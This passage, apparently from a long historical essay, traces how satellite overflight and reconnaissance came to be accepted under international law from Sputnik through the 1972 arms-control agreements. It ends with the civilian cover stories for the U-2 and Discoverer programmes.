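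The Army got the next chance. Popular Science's *The Interservice Rivalry that Delayed America's First Satellite Launch* recounts that the Army's missile commander had told Wernher von Braun, the day after Sputnik, to quietly prepare a rocket that had been stored for more than a year. That rocket put Explorer 1 into orbit on 31 January 1958. Vanguard 1, which weighed about 1.5 kilograms, was the second American satellite and the fourth overall.

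Neither Explorer 1 nor Vanguard 1 crossed the Soviet Union. Vanguard's managers wanted to use the Earth's rotation to give their rocket extra speed, so they planned an orbit that stayed within about 30 degrees of the equator, according to NASA's *From Sputnik I to TV-3*. Both satellites went a few degrees further, but not as far north as the Soviet border. The Soviet satellites crossed the United States several times a day, as Korolev had known they would. His September 1956 plan for Object D, reproduced in Nebraska Studies' *Reporting the Space Race*, includes a table that predicted 124 minutes of flight over North America each day, spread over nine orbits.

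### What Quarles told the National Security Council

The National Security Council (1957) minutes show that most of Eisenhower's advisers were worried about prestige when they discussed Sputnik on 10 October. Allen Dulles described a Soviet propaganda campaign that linked the satellite with a new missile and a hydrogen bomb test. Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, called the first foreign reactions "pretty somber".

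Donald Quarles, by then deputy secretary of defense, said that launching first had never been a major objective of the American programme, but that the programme had aimed to establish the freedom of outer space. He said the Soviets had "proved very helpful" with this, since their satellite had flown over practically every nation on Earth without protest so far. He added that the launch was very significant for the development of reconnaissance satellites.

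He had made the same point to Eisenhower privately two days earlier. According to American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air*, the president responded by asking about a reconnaissance satellite.

This is good evidence that the legal aim of 1955 still mattered, since Quarles was speaking in secret and had no public to persuade. But he had helped create a programme that had just lost a race, so he had a reason to look for benefits in losing. His remarks on overflight also take up only a few lines of a long discussion. The council's formal conclusions endorse Eisenhower's wish to keep to the existing scientific programme and don't mention the freedom of space.

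Eisenhower also raised a newspaper story in which two supposed intelligence experts claimed that Sputnik was photographing the United States. Quarles thought the story was groundless but conceded that nobody could be certain. So the American government tolerated a satellite whose contents it could not check, and it had a strong reason to, because a protest would have damaged the case for its own reconnaissance satellites.

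### Why Moscow could no longer demand consent

Governments' silence could count as acquiescence because they could hardly have missed Sputnik. It transmitted at about 20 and 40 megahertz, instead of the 108 megahertz that the IGY's organisers had chosen, so amateurs with short-wave equipment could pick up its signals. Pravda's *Announcement of the First Satellite* (1957) gave the frequencies, the orbit and the times when the satellite would pass over Moscow.

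Ten days before the launch, Riabikov and Rudnev (1957), in *Note of V. M. Riabikov, K. N. Rudnev, and Others*, also recommended to the party leadership that bulletins list when the satellite would pass over cities on other continents. They noted that pieces of the rocket might survive re-entry and land abroad, including in capitalist states. They judged the danger to people to be very small and did not think anyone could work out the missile's design from the fragments. They did not discuss whether the Soviet Union needed permission to fly over other countries.

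After Sputnik, the Soviet government could hardly claim that a satellite needed the consent of the states below it. A state's conduct is evidence of what it believes the law to be, and the Soviet Union had sought no one's consent. If it had accused an American satellite of trespassing, it would have been admitting that Sputnik had trespassed almost everywhere. Because of the bulletins, it could not have claimed that it didn't know where Sputnik was going.

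This made Soviet practice more valuable to Washington than Soviet silence. A government that stays silent can later say that it had not noticed, or that it was being polite about a scientific experiment, but it would find it much harder to explain away a satellite of its own.

The Soviet Union also had a continuing interest in free passage. When it announced Sputnik, it promised to launch several more satellites during the IGY. Every satellite's path crosses the equator, where there was no Soviet territory, and the Earth turns beneath the orbit, so any satellite that stays up for long passes over many countries. A rule requiring consent would have let each of those countries obstruct the Soviet space programme.

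None of this answered Khrushchev's objection at Geneva, which was to inspection rather than passage.

### How Soviet legal writers adjusted

The usual account is that Soviet lawyers claimed sovereignty to an unlimited height until Sputnik made the claim inconvenient. This account appears in a US Air Force paper on space law from about 1966, released by the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites. According to the paper, the Soviet Union used the claim against the American balloons in 1956, but after Sputnik its writers needed a theory that made satellites legal and espionage from space illegal.

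Osofsky gives a similar account in *Recent Developments in the Soviet-American Dialogue on the Law of Outer Space*. He attributes the unlimited claim to two jurists, Kislov and Krylov, whose article came out in March 1956, a month after the balloon protests. They relied on the old maxim *usque ad coelum* ("up to the heavens"), which holds that whoever controls the land also controls the air above it.

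The reversal was probably less dramatic than this. Crane (1962), in *Soviet Attitude Toward International Space Law*, notes that Western readers disagreed about whether Kislov and Krylov were claiming outer space as well or only the whole of the airspace. Crane found just one Soviet text that clearly extended sovereignty beyond the airspace. It appeared after Sputnik, and its argument rested on security rather than the old maxim.

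Other Soviet writers had suggested limits before 1957. A 1955 textbook by Lisovsky included the stratosphere in a state's airspace, putting its top at 75 kilometres. The Soviet legal encyclopedia stated in 1956 that nobody had fixed a ceiling, but that in practice it depended on how high aircraft could fly. Like American policy, Soviet law was therefore vague about space before Sputnik, probably for much the same reason.

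The Soviet position soon became more definite. On 17 October 1957, thirteen days after Sputnik's launch, the jurist G. Zadorozhny published an article on satellites and international law in the newspaper *Sovetskaya Rossiya*. He argued that airspace ended at the greatest height aircraft could reach, and he was the first Soviet writer to compare the space above it with the high seas, where any state's ships may sail. This boundary suited the Soviet Union because it made Sputnik's passage over other countries legal while keeping flights by U-2 aircraft over Soviet territory illegal.

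Zadorozhny also argued that states had created a new custom by not protesting against Soviet and American satellites. G. P. Zhukov, another leading Soviet space lawyer, agreed, but thought states had accepted peaceful activity in space without accepting any particular height as the boundary.

Kovalev and Cheprov, and later Osnitskaya, rejected the argument from silence, maintaining that a state does not consent merely by failing to object. They preferred to ask whether a satellite threatened the security of the state below, a test that would let that state object to it at almost any height. Osofsky points out that other countries could have used the same test against Soviet satellites.

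These jurists were not simply speaking for their government, and Crane warns that the official position often has to be inferred from their writings. But they seem to have agreed that Sputnik was lawful, and were arguing about which satellites a state could still oppose. Consistent with this, Crane wrote in 1962 that the Soviet government had never officially protested against any American activity in space. The closest it had come was a semi-official complaint from a commission of the Soviet Academy of Sciences about Project West Ford, an American plan to scatter copper needles in orbit.

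### Would Moscow have protested if Vanguard had flown first?

There were good reasons at the time to expect a Soviet protest. RAND's Paul Kecskemeti had predicted one in 1950. According to the summary of his paper in Invention & Technology's *How America Chose Not To Beat Sputnik Into Space*, he thought the Kremlin might also threaten countries that hosted American bases. Soviet protests against the balloons and the U-2 in 1956 seemed to support his prediction. Vanguard was a Navy project, so Moscow could easily have called it military. If Vanguard had flown first, no Soviet satellite would have been in orbit to make the complaint look hypocritical.

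But Moscow could already have objected when the White House announced the satellite in July 1955. Loftus Becker, the State Department's legal adviser, told a Senate committee in May 1958 that no nation had protested against the American or Soviet announcements.

Declassified Soviet papers show that Moscow had not yet approved a satellite when Leonid Sedov predicted one to journalists in Copenhagen on 2 August 1955. Siddiqi doubts that Sedov was speaking on his own authority.

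Three days later, *Note of M. V. Khrunichev, V. M. Riabikov, and S. P. Korolev* (1955) cited the American press reports and proposed a satellite of 1.5 to 2 tons. It would use the R-7, the intercontinental missile that Korolev was developing. The satellite's possible uses ranged from measuring cosmic rays to photographic reconnaissance for making accurate maps. The party leadership approved the idea on 8 August, ten days after the White House statement, in a decree of two short paragraphs, *On the Creation of an Artificial Satellite of the Earth* (CPSU Central Committee, 1955). Neither document mentions the possibility of a protest.

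A misunderstanding a year later may be better evidence. In September 1956 the US Army tested one of von Braun's rockets in Florida with a dummy upper stage. Korolev believed this was a secret attempt to launch a satellite, and in January 1957 he told his government that the Americans had tried and failed. The government therefore had reason to think that an American satellite might soon pass overhead. It responded in February by approving Korolev's simpler satellite so that the Soviet Union could launch one first.

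This test is imperfect because nothing had reached orbit, so Moscow had no flight to protest, and because Korolev was an engineer seeking permission to launch, not a diplomat. Still, news of an American satellite twice led the Soviet leadership to speed up its own work, and there is no sign that it prepared a legal objection either time.

Moscow did not protest against Explorer or Vanguard, but Sputnik had already flown by then, so we can't tell from Moscow's silence how it would have behaved without Sputnik. Vanguard's orbit is more relevant because it did not pass over the Soviet Union. Moscow could therefore have protested only against the principle that satellites may fly over other countries, which its own satellite was going to do.

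A formal protest against Vanguard therefore seems unlikely. Moscow would more probably have said little. It could later have argued that tolerating a scientific satellite during the IGY did not oblige it to tolerate anything else. Sputnik made that position harder to hold on the question of passage.

The answer might have been different if the Soviet Union had had no satellite under construction, because it would then have had nothing to lose by insisting on consent. Its restraint probably owed more to its own space programme than to the peaceful appearance of the American one.

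### What the civilian framing contributed

Sputnik had a civilian framing too. The public announcement presented it as part of the IGY, and the science was real but modest. Like Vanguard, Sputnik would provide data on the upper atmosphere and ionosphere.

But Sputnik's launcher was a slightly modified R-7 missile. Riabikov and Rudnev told the party leadership that the launch would also test the missile's structure at the speeds needed for ranges well beyond 8,000 kilometres. The defence ministry and the KGB tracked the flight with radio direction finders. Most of this was easy to guess. The Soviet news agency had announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile in August, and Allen Dulles told the council on 10 October that the Soviets had combined their missile and satellite programmes.

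No government protested against the rocket, and none protested when Explorer 1 flew on a descendant of the Army's Redstone missile. If anyone on the Stewart Committee preferred the Navy's rocket because it looked more civilian, that preference does not seem to have helped the United States win acceptance of satellite overflight.

The IGY was more useful, because it let both governments announce their plans long before they launched anything. *Artificial Satellites* (1957), an editorial comment in the American Journal of International Law, records that the Soviet Union presented a brief report of its plans to the IGY's organisers in Barcelona in September 1956. Before that, according to the Wilson Center's *New Sources on Sputnik*, the head of the Soviet IGY committee had to complain to Khrushchev that secrecy rules prevented him from confirming or denying that a satellite existed. By October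 1957, other governments had had more than two years to object to the American plan and a year to object to the Soviet one.

The IGY also helped bring the Soviet Union into space sooner. Korolev had been proposing satellites for years without much success. Siddiqi argues that the White House announcement gave Korolev a deadline and new urgency, because he could now promise to launch before the Americans. The chance to display Soviet science during the IGY probably helped win approval, as did the satellite's possible military uses. Vanguard's main contribution to the freedom of space may have been that its announcement encouraged the country most likely to object to overflight to launch a satellite of its own. But much of this was due to rivalry, and an openly military American satellite might have provoked the same race.

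Scientists treated Sputnik as a shared achievement. When the news reached Washington during a reception at the Soviet embassy for IGY delegates, the American delegate Lloyd Berkner called for silence and congratulated his hosts. Vanguard's tracking stations were built for a different frequency, but within about two weeks they had adapted their equipment to follow the Soviet satellite. The wider American public was less comfortable, and many people wondered what would stop the Soviet Union from putting nuclear warheads on a larger satellite. Scientific cooperation also had limits in private. When Moscow offered to carry American instruments on a Soviet satellite, Quarles wanted to find a good reason to refuse, because the American instruments were better.

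The scientific label also limited what states had accepted. In his Senate testimony, Becker said that the lack of protest implied agreement to satellites designed for scientific purposes, and only during the IGY, which would end that December. He denied that the United States had given up its right to object to satellites. He said it recognised no upper limit to its sovereignty and could quite rationally claim everything up to 10,000 miles, since traces of atmosphere extended that far.

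This was an odd thing for the American government to say after working for three years to establish the freedom of space. Becker presumably wanted to be able to object to a future Soviet satellite. But his reading of the precedent was close to that of Zhukov, who also thought that states had accepted only peaceful flights. Neither reading clearly covered reconnaissance satellites, and Soviet writers were soon arguing that spying from orbit was illegal.

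## Why did Moscow still object to reconnaissance satellites, and what ended the objection?

Moscow objected to reconnaissance satellites because they photographed things it wanted to keep secret, and a right of passage did not address that objection. In June 1962 Soviet diplomats began pressing the United Nations to condemn intelligence gathering from orbit. They stopped in the second half of 1963 but never conceded that the practice was legal.

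The Soviet Union most likely dropped its objection because it had come to value its own camera satellites. That can't be the whole explanation, because it was already flying some while its diplomats were still campaigning against reconnaissance from space.

### The Soviet draft of 1962

The UN General Assembly first dealt with satellites passing over other countries. In December 1961 it unanimously adopted Resolution 1721, which the United States had drafted and which recommended that states treat outer space as free for all of them to explore and use, in conformity with international law. The resolution did not mention photographing the ground.

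In June 1962, the Soviet Union tried to fill that gap by presenting a draft declaration of nine principles in Geneva. Christol's *The International Law of Outer Space* reprints the version dated 10 September. Under the second principle, every state could use outer space and none could claim sovereignty there. The eighth principle declared that using satellites to collect intelligence in foreign territory was "incompatible with the objectives of mankind in its conquest of outer space". The draft thus accepted the freedom of space that American planners had wanted since 1955, but condemned reconnaissance, their main reason for wanting it.

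Moscow accepted satellite pictures taken to study the weather. On 8 June 1962, also in Geneva, Soviet and American representatives provisionally agreed to exchange data from their weather satellites, including selected pictures of cloud cover.

The Western powers rejected the Soviet draft. The Press' *Warning On Military Uses Of Outer Space* (1962), a New Zealand newspaper report, describes a six-month deadlock in which the paragraph on intelligence was the main obstacle. The dispute also affected the return of fallen spacecraft. Under Soviet proposals, countries would have had no duty to return reconnaissance satellites, which mattered to the United States because its satellites sent their film back in capsules. In December 1962 the General Assembly noted "with regret" that its space committee had made no recommendations on any legal question.

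The United Nations' *First Committee, 1291st Meeting* (1962) records the two sides' arguments that month. Hungary's delegate, who supported the Soviet draft, complained that the United States had reportedly launched up to twenty satellites to photograph other countries. He said that if Americans believed they had a right to spy, they must accept that others did too. Britain replied that some of the Soviet principles were really political disputes, and proposed four principles of its own that left out intelligence.

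Most other governments followed their allies. In *Reconnaissance Satellites*, a 1967 article in the McGill Law Journal, Soraghan found that Western delegates supported the United States, communist ones supported the Soviet Union, and neutral countries took no position. Because the United States was already flying the satellites, the neutral countries' silence helped it.

### Washington's answer

President Kennedy had anticipated the problem. According to Richelson's *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976* (2007), he ordered a review on 26 May 1962 to make sure that space negotiations did not restrict American reconnaissance. The resulting policy appears in the U.S. State Department's *Record of Action at the 502d Meeting of the National Security Council* (10 July 1962).

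The legal basis for the American position was that outer space is free, "as are the high seas". A ship may observe a country's coast from outside its waters, so by analogy a satellite may observe the ground from outside the country's airspace. American officials were never to imply that reconnaissance was illegitimate or not a "peaceful use" of space.

Officials were also to avoid the word "reconnaissance" in public where they could, and speak of "observation" or "photographic" satellites. The policy called for urgent studies of whether the government could release mapping data, or occasionally describe its Tiros and Nimbus weather satellites as "photographic". It also asked NASA to look into speeding up cooperation with other countries on civilian observation. Officials hoped that maps and weather pictures would win wider acceptance for photography from space, just as Vanguard's scientific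 purpose had made satellites passing overhead acceptable.

US officials decided against a complete cover story. The CIA's *Draft Report on Satellite Reconnaissance Programs*, an earlier version of the policy paper, concluded that hiding the satellites inside NASA's scientific programme was not feasible. It also advised against secret launches and public denials. The government had already admitted it was developing such satellites, and a denial would undermine its claim that they were legitimate. Secret launches would also break the UN registration system that the United States itself had proposed.

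Washington chose to say as little as possible about its military launches, because a reconnaissance programme could not work with the openness that Vanguard's scientists had planned. It would describe each one in the same vague terms, without giving its particular purpose. Except under certain disarmament agreements, it would not declare what equipment a satellite carried, announce all launches in advance or allow inspection before launch.

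According to the draft, officials thought silence would help because Soviet leaders "would feel compelled for reasons of prestige to react very strongly" if the United States openly challenged Moscow on reconnaissance. American diplomats were therefore to brief allies and selected neutrals orally, generally one government at a time, and leave no documents behind. They were also to avoid forcing a vote unless they expected to win.

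Some insiders opposed the secrecy around American reconnaissance satellites. In 1959 Richard Leghorn, whose company built the camera for Corona, the first successful American photographic satellite, argued that secrecy made people associate satellites with espionage, which he called the "worst possible" context. But Richelson shows that proposals for more openness usually failed. In June 1963, for example, the CIA objected to a proposal to release mapping data, which was meant to make photography from space seem more legitimate. The Soviet campaign against the satellites faded within months, so maps from spy satellites can hardly have ended it.

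### What did "peaceful" mean?

The American and Soviet governments both wanted space kept for peaceful purposes, but they disagreed about what "peaceful" meant. Soviet lawyers took it to mean non-military. G. P. Zhukov wrote in May 1963 that the peaceful use of space "excludes any measures of a military nature". By that definition, a satellite that collected military intelligence was not peaceful, even if it harmed no one.

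The United States took "peaceful" to mean non-aggressive. The UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force, but it allows states to keep armies and defend themselves. On this view, a country that may run a radar station in peacetime may also run a camera in orbit. The 1958 law that created NASA dedicated American activities in space to peaceful purposes and also gave the Defense Department a role there, so Congress evidently saw no contradiction. The CIA draft suggested citing the Soviet cosmonaut Gherman Titov, whose observations of the Earth from Vostok 2 the United States would also call peaceful.

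Soraghan considered both definitions tenable, since diplomats had used the word in both senses, but thought the American one stronger. The Soviet definition was also awkward for a country that had launched Sputnik on a modified intercontinental missile and had its own military plans for space. Moscow began to back away from it in the spring of 1963. In April the Czechoslovak delegate opposed a clause that would have prohibited using space for war. In May the Soviet delegate said that a ban on military uses could come only as part of general disarmament. Robert Crane, who wrote the 1962 study of Soviet space law, took this to mean that Moscow now regarded military uses as legal. Soraghan concluded more cautiously that Moscow had only stopped trying to have them declared illegal.

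The Soviet Union held to its position on reconnaissance at that meeting, arguing that collecting another state's secrets is espionage wherever the collector is. The same delegate said that espionage was "inadmissible" in any environment. Soviet spokesmen applied this even to observation from the high seas, although they had apparently made no legal objection to such observation at the time of the U-2 and RB-47 incidents. They claimed that a state's sovereignty covered its secrets as well as its territory.

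That claim suited Soviet interests unusually well. Unlike the security test that some Soviet jurists had favoured earlier, a rule protecting secrets was unlikely to be used against Soviet satellites, because Western governments had fewer secrets of this kind and did not want such a rule.

The Soviet espionage argument was legally weak, however. Spying breaks the domestic law of almost every country, but American lawyers pointed out that states which had been spied on did not demand redress under international law. The traditional definition of a spy also involved someone working secretly inside the territory concerned. Soviet delegates had a better answer to the comparison between space and the high seas. They noted that governments regularly closed parts of the sea for tests or declared them dangerous, and that the United States had set up air defence identification zones off its own coasts.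 These examples showed that the freedom of the seas had limits, but not that it excluded watching another country's coast from the high seas, which many states did, including the Soviet Union.

The more serious disagreement was about what the photographs were for. Khrushchev argued that only a country planning to strike first needed to know where missile bases were, because it would want to destroy them before the other side could retaliate. Soraghan replied that an attacker would probably hold some missiles back, which the victim would need to find. Photographs also let each side count the other's weapons and avoid building more than it needed.

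Both arguments have some force, since the same picture can reassure a government or help it choose targets. Howard Taubenfeld, an American law professor, tried to separate these uses in *Surveillance from Space* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1963). He thought that satellites giving warning of incoming missiles were clearly defensive, while those used for targeting were harder to justify. But he admitted that the line was arbitrary and that nobody could objectively measure a government's intentions. He also noted that if satellite photography was legal because it took place outside national territory, as the United States argued, then aerial photography inside national airspace was presumably illegal, and the United States was still doing that in some parts of the world.

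### When the objection stopped

Khrushchev never seemed as troubled by satellite reconnaissance in private as his diplomats were in public. *From U-2 to CORONA* (Sislin and Caddell, 2017) collects his remarks. At the Paris summit in May 1960, furious about the U-2, he said that American satellites could take as many pictures as they wanted. In July 1962, weeks after his government presented its draft in Geneva, he told the American ambassador that he had seen Soviet satellite photographs of airfields, factories and aircraft. A year later he told the Belgian statesman Paul-Henri Spaak that it was possible to photograph the whole United States, and that he assumed the Americans were doing the same to the Soviet Union.

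The public campaign lasted longer. Soviet delegates were still calling satellite reconnaissance illegal in May 1963, and the jurist E. Korovin repeated the charge in an article that September. Accounts of when the objections stopped differ slightly. Soraghan found no Soviet reference to the subject at the UN space committee's meetings in September and November, but Sislin and Caddell report that the Soviet ambassador to the UN was still seeking a ban in September. The change therefore came in the autumn of 1963, or a few months earlier if the diplomats had already lost interest.

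In December 1963 the Soviet Union voted for Resolution 1962, which set out legal principles for space but did not mention reconnaissance. The CIA's *Possible Disclosure of Satellite Reconnaissance*, a copy of a State Department memorandum from January 1964, describes the Soviet position on a ban on reconnaissance satellites as "relaxed (but not abandoned)". That seems right, because Soviet writers kept attacking American "espionage" from space but no longer called it a violation of international law. The next Soviet proposal on returning fallen spacecraft also dropped the explicit exception for reconnaissance satellites. But it covered only craft launched in accordance with the 1963 declaration, so Moscow could revive the exception later.

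### Why it stopped

The Soviet Union had its own camera satellite, Zenit, an unmanned relative of the Vostok spacecraft. It flew under the general name Cosmos, which the Soviet Union also gave to scientific satellites. Soraghan cites a count of three Soviet reconnaissance flights in 1962, eight in 1963 and thirteen in 1964. American officials knew about the flights. *In 1963, CIA Said It Had Copies of Soviet Spysat Images* (Aftergood, 2015) describes a memorandum of a July 1963 telephone call in which the CIA's director told the secretary of state that the agency had "good reproductions" of Soviet satellite pictures.

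The timing fits, and the State Department memorandum of January 1964 also suggested that experience with these satellites might partly explain the new Soviet attitude. A ban would have forced Moscow to give up a working system or break a rule it had proposed itself. But Khrushchev had already seen Soviet satellite photographs by July 1962, and his diplomats went on demanding a ban for at least ten more months. Perhaps, after a handful of early flights, the programme became important enough to change foreign policy only with the eight flights of 1963. Or the diplomats may have kept using the argument because it embarrassed Washington, and dropped it when it got in the way of something else.

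Moscow had been able to end the U-2 flights with a missile, but if it could not yet shoot down a satellite, it had to rely on diplomacy. This helps explain why its objection took the form of a draft declaration, but not why the objection faded just when American analysts thought a weapon might be arriving. In August 1960 American intelligence predicted, in the U.S. State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate*, that the Soviet Union might be able to destroy satellites after several orbits by about 1963 to 1966. The CIA draft of 1962 also expected some capability by 1963.

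By then, attacking American satellites would have been risky for Moscow anyway. The United States could attack Soviet satellites in return, and it was trying to make an attack politically damaging as well by spreading the idea that interfering with any spacecraft in peacetime was illegal. For the same reason, the July 1962 policy kept American work on anti-satellite weapons out of public view.

American silence probably made it easier for Moscow to drop its objection, but it doesn't seem to have given Moscow a reason to do so. No president publicly displayed a satellite photograph of a Soviet missile base, so no Soviet leader had to explain why he tolerated the satellites. The Soviet government, which was hiding its own programme, benefited from the same discretion. However, the evidence that silence worked comes mostly from American officials' predictions of how Moscow would react. Their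 policy had also been in force for nearly a year before Soviet diplomats dropped the objection. The silence was only partial, because newspapers wrote about the satellites and Senator Albert Gore defended observation from space at the UN in December 1962.

Arms control may have given Moscow a reason to drop its objection. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The United States would monitor it partly with Vela satellites, built to detect nuclear explosions from space. Moscow had always resisted foreign inspectors on its territory, and a treaty that each side could check from outside did not require them. The Soviet government also wanted a declaration of principles on space, and the State Department memorandum concluded that the Soviet retreat on reconnaissance made agreement possible. This does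 not prove that Soviet leaders gave up the objection in exchange for either agreement, but by late 1963 it was obstructing agreements they wanted.

Khrushchev may also have thought that satellites revealed fairly little. In 1962 he told the American ambassador that photographs did not show what aircraft were for or what factories made, and that essential information could always be concealed. Satellites were beginning to reveal more, however. The first American Gambit satellite flew in 1963, and its photographs were roughly as good as those from a U-2, according to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, though even very sharp photographs do not show what is happening inside a building.

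Historians and lawyers weigh these reasons differently. Sislin and Caddell argue that both powers accepted satellite reconnaissance because they gained more from free access to space than they lost. They also state that by 1962 neither side significantly protested against the other's satellites, which is hard to reconcile with the Soviet draft. Soraghan, writing soon after the events, thought Moscow might have come to value reconnaissance, but considered it just as possible that Moscow wanted to preserve its freedom for future military activity in space. His second explanation accounts well for the retreat on "peaceful" that spring, but less well for the change on reconnaissance, which Soviet delegates were still condemning at the same meetings. The growth of Zenit better explains why Moscow later dropped that objection, and the 1963 negotiations are a likely reason for the timing.

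Moscow never formally conceded the point, possibly because it was holding back recognition as something to trade, as Thomas Hughes, the State Department's intelligence chief, suggested in 1964. By then Khrushchev was willing to joke about the subject. In May 1964 he told the American journalist Drew Pearson that he would be delighted to meet President Johnson and exchange photographs. He was trying to persuade the United States to stop flying aircraft over Cuba, and argued that satellites could provide the information it needed.

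### What the Outer Space Treaty left out

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made the freedom of space binding law. Article I allows all states to explore and use outer space. Article IV forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit and reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes, but it does not apply the words "peaceful purposes" to Earth orbit, where the reconnaissance satellites were.

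The omission was deliberate. Delegates from Egypt (then the United Arab Republic), Argentina and India asked for a wider rule, and India offered a draft. The United States and the Soviet Union refused. Arthur Goldberg, the American representative, said that broadening every provision would not be "practical or realistic". Soraghan reads the refusal as a way for the two powers to avoid resolving their old argument about what "peaceful" meant. By 1967 they shared an interest in leaving it unresolved, against the wishes of countries that had no satellites.

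The treaty neither authorised nor prohibited photographing another country from orbit. It required states to act in accordance with international law, so a Soviet lawyer could still argue that satellite espionage broke that law, but both governments were sending up more cameras every year.

### How the 1972 agreements protected the satellites

The next step came from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in Helsinki in November 1969. Each side needed a way to check the other's missiles without inspectors on the ground. American analysts had become confident that satellites could do this. In 1968 they stated flatly that the Soviet Union had begun no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year, because they believed Corona would have photographed any.

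In May 1969 NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, suggested a more open method. In a top-secret paper to the leading national security officials, he proposed an "open satellite system" whose only job would be to verify the treaty. Neither country would have to reveal its secret satellites, and both could say they were using space peacefully. If a secret satellite discovered a violation, the open one would also provide a respectable basis for complaining about it. The system would have been a clear case of open dual use, run by a civilian agency, but the government did not accept the idea, so nobody found out whether Moscow would have agreed to it.

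The negotiators instead settled on a euphemism, "national technical means of verification", which covered satellites, radars, listening posts and anything else a country used to watch the other from outside. The Space Review quotes an American report that by late 1970 Soviet negotiators wanted "to protect their own satellite capability". The two sides already had an informal understanding that neither would interfere with the other's national means. The Soviet Union had tested anti-satellite weapons that October, so its restraint was no longer due to an inability to attack satellites.

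The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed in May 1972, limited defences against missiles. Under Article XII, each party would check compliance using its national technical means, in a manner consistent with international law, and neither would interfere with the other's means when they operated in that way. The article also banned "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification, but did not require either party to change its existing construction practices. The Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, signed at the same time, included matching rules.

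This was much more than Khrushchev had offered in private, because his successors accepted a duty not to hide certain things.

However, the protection covered only verification of these agreements between these two countries, and gave nobody a general right to satellite photography. It was also slightly circular, because it protected only observation that was consistent with international law, and the two governments had never agreed on what international law allowed. American officials noticed this and planned to put on record that the obligation required no change in current practices. The Soviet delegation had agreed to stay silent, but in February 1972 the delegation changed its mind and said it would answer any such statement by declaring Article XII adequate as it stood. American agencies then disagreed about whether to make the statement. The National Reconnaissance Office's observer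 worried that without one, Moscow might challenge the satellites later.

The satellites' abilities also influenced what the two sides could sensibly limit. Missile silos and defensive sites were large, fixed and slow to build, so a satellite could count them. Multiple warheads on one missile were harder to monitor. In 1969 the negotiators considered banning tests that released multiple objects in space, but American reconnaissance satellites also did this when they dropped their film capsules. The National Reconnaissance Office could not find a definition that would ban the tests without affecting the satellites, and the negotiators left multiple warheads for later. Any similar clause for AI data centres would need an agreed limit on something that satellites can detect.

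Officials who ran the satellites worried throughout the talks that the negotiators expected too much of the satellites. They also insisted that nobody mention the satellites in public, even though Congress and the public had to believe in them to trust the treaty. The United States kept secret the fact that it photographed other countries from orbit until 1978, six years after it signed an agreement that depended on those photographs.

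## What happened when civilian covers were exposed?

Exposure harmed the United States badly in some cases and hardly at all in others. The U-2's weather cover story collapsed within a week in May 1960. The cover for the Corona satellites became less believable over several years, but this caused no crisis. In Iraq in the 1990s, United Nations weapons inspectors really were looking for weapons, but reports that American intelligence had exploited their work still badly damaged their organisation. A worldwide network of earthquake stations ran for decades on equipment bought by a nuclear-detection programme, but this was public knowledge, so there was no cover to expose.

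A real civilian purpose therefore gave some protection, but not enough. It mattered at least as much whether officials had denied the other purpose, and whether the programme needed the goodwill of the people they had misled.

### The U-2 as a weather aircraft

The U-2 needed a cover story because its glider-like wings and strange landing gear would prompt questions at any foreign airfield. Richard Bissell's staff at the CIA began writing one in February 1956, the month Moscow exhibited American balloons that had supposedly been studying the weather. They chose weather research again. On 7 May the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the civilian agency that became NASA in 1958, announced that the Air Force's weather service would fly a new Lockheed aircraft at up to 55,000 feet to study the jet stream, clouds and cosmic rays. The aircraft would actually fly for the CIA, at far higher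 altitudes.

Some of the research did take place. Roadrunners Internationale, a website on the aircraft's history, lists CIA flights over three typhoons in 1958, which helped the Air Force's storm research and made the cover more believable. But studying typhoons did not require flights over the Soviet Union.

James Killian and Edwin Land, who had backed the U-2 from the start, told Bissell in June 1956 that if the Soviets brought one down, the United States should admit to the flights and say that it was guarding against surprise attack. Officials put the idea aside and never came back to it. They planned to keep to the weather story even if the Soviets captured the pilot. They thought capture was unlikely because the CIA had assured the White House that no pilot would survive.

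When Francis Gary Powers disappeared on 1 May 1960, US officials used a prepared cover story. On 3 May NASA announced that a weather aircraft was missing in Turkey and that its pilot had reported trouble with his oxygen. If the Soviets then produced wreckage, NASA could say that he had passed out and drifted across the border. NASA also said the flight had started from a Turkish base, to hide that Powers had taken off from Pakistan.

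Khrushchev announced on 5 May that his forces had shot down a spy plane, but did not mention the pilot. The State Department and NASA repeated the weather story that day and added new details. NASA even showed reporters a U-2 with fake NASA markings; *U-2 Spy Planes* (Reade, 2011) includes a photograph of it. On 7 May Khrushchev revealed that the pilot, Powers, was alive and had confessed. He later wrote that he had held this back so the Americans would keep telling their story. NASA's *U-2*, a short note on the agency's website, now calls the press release a cover story.

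Allen Dulles offered to take the blame and resign as director of the CIA. Eisenhower refused because he didn't want to look as if he had lost control of his government. On 11 May he publicly accepted responsibility. The Paris summit collapsed the following week. In July the Japanese government, under pressure from protesters, asked the United States to remove the U-2s based there. The CIA closed the unit there the next day, and no U-2 operated from an overseas base for more than six months.

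The flight itself caused some of this. Khrushchev demanded an apology for it in Paris, and he would surely have done so even if Washington had said nothing. But the lie made the American government look foolish as well as aggressive, and it involved NASA, which was less than two years old and wanted other countries to cooperate with its space programme. NASA's head, Keith Glennan, thought the agency should distance itself from the U-2 as fast as possible, and that summer it stopped supporting the weather story.

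### Discoverer

Corona had a similar cover that held up much better. From February 1959 the Air Force launched the Discoverer satellites, which it presented as engineering and biological research. Each was supposed to drop a capsule for an aircraft to catch over the Pacific. The capsules were really meant to bring back film, and in August 1960 Discoverer 14 returned the first photographs of the Soviet Union from orbit.

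Officials worked out in advance what to say about each flight. NRO's *Primary and Secondary Cover Stories for the DISCOVERER (Satellite) Program* (1960), a memorandum written two weeks after that success, sets out their plans. Reporters knew that a recent satellite had used too much gas to steady itself and had nearly tumbled, so officials planned to describe the next launch as an engineering study of stability. They would say that later flights were meant to test better engines and a new guidance system, measure infrared radiation or bring a primate back from orbit. Much of this was plausible because the satellites did have these problems and some flights did carry other experiments.

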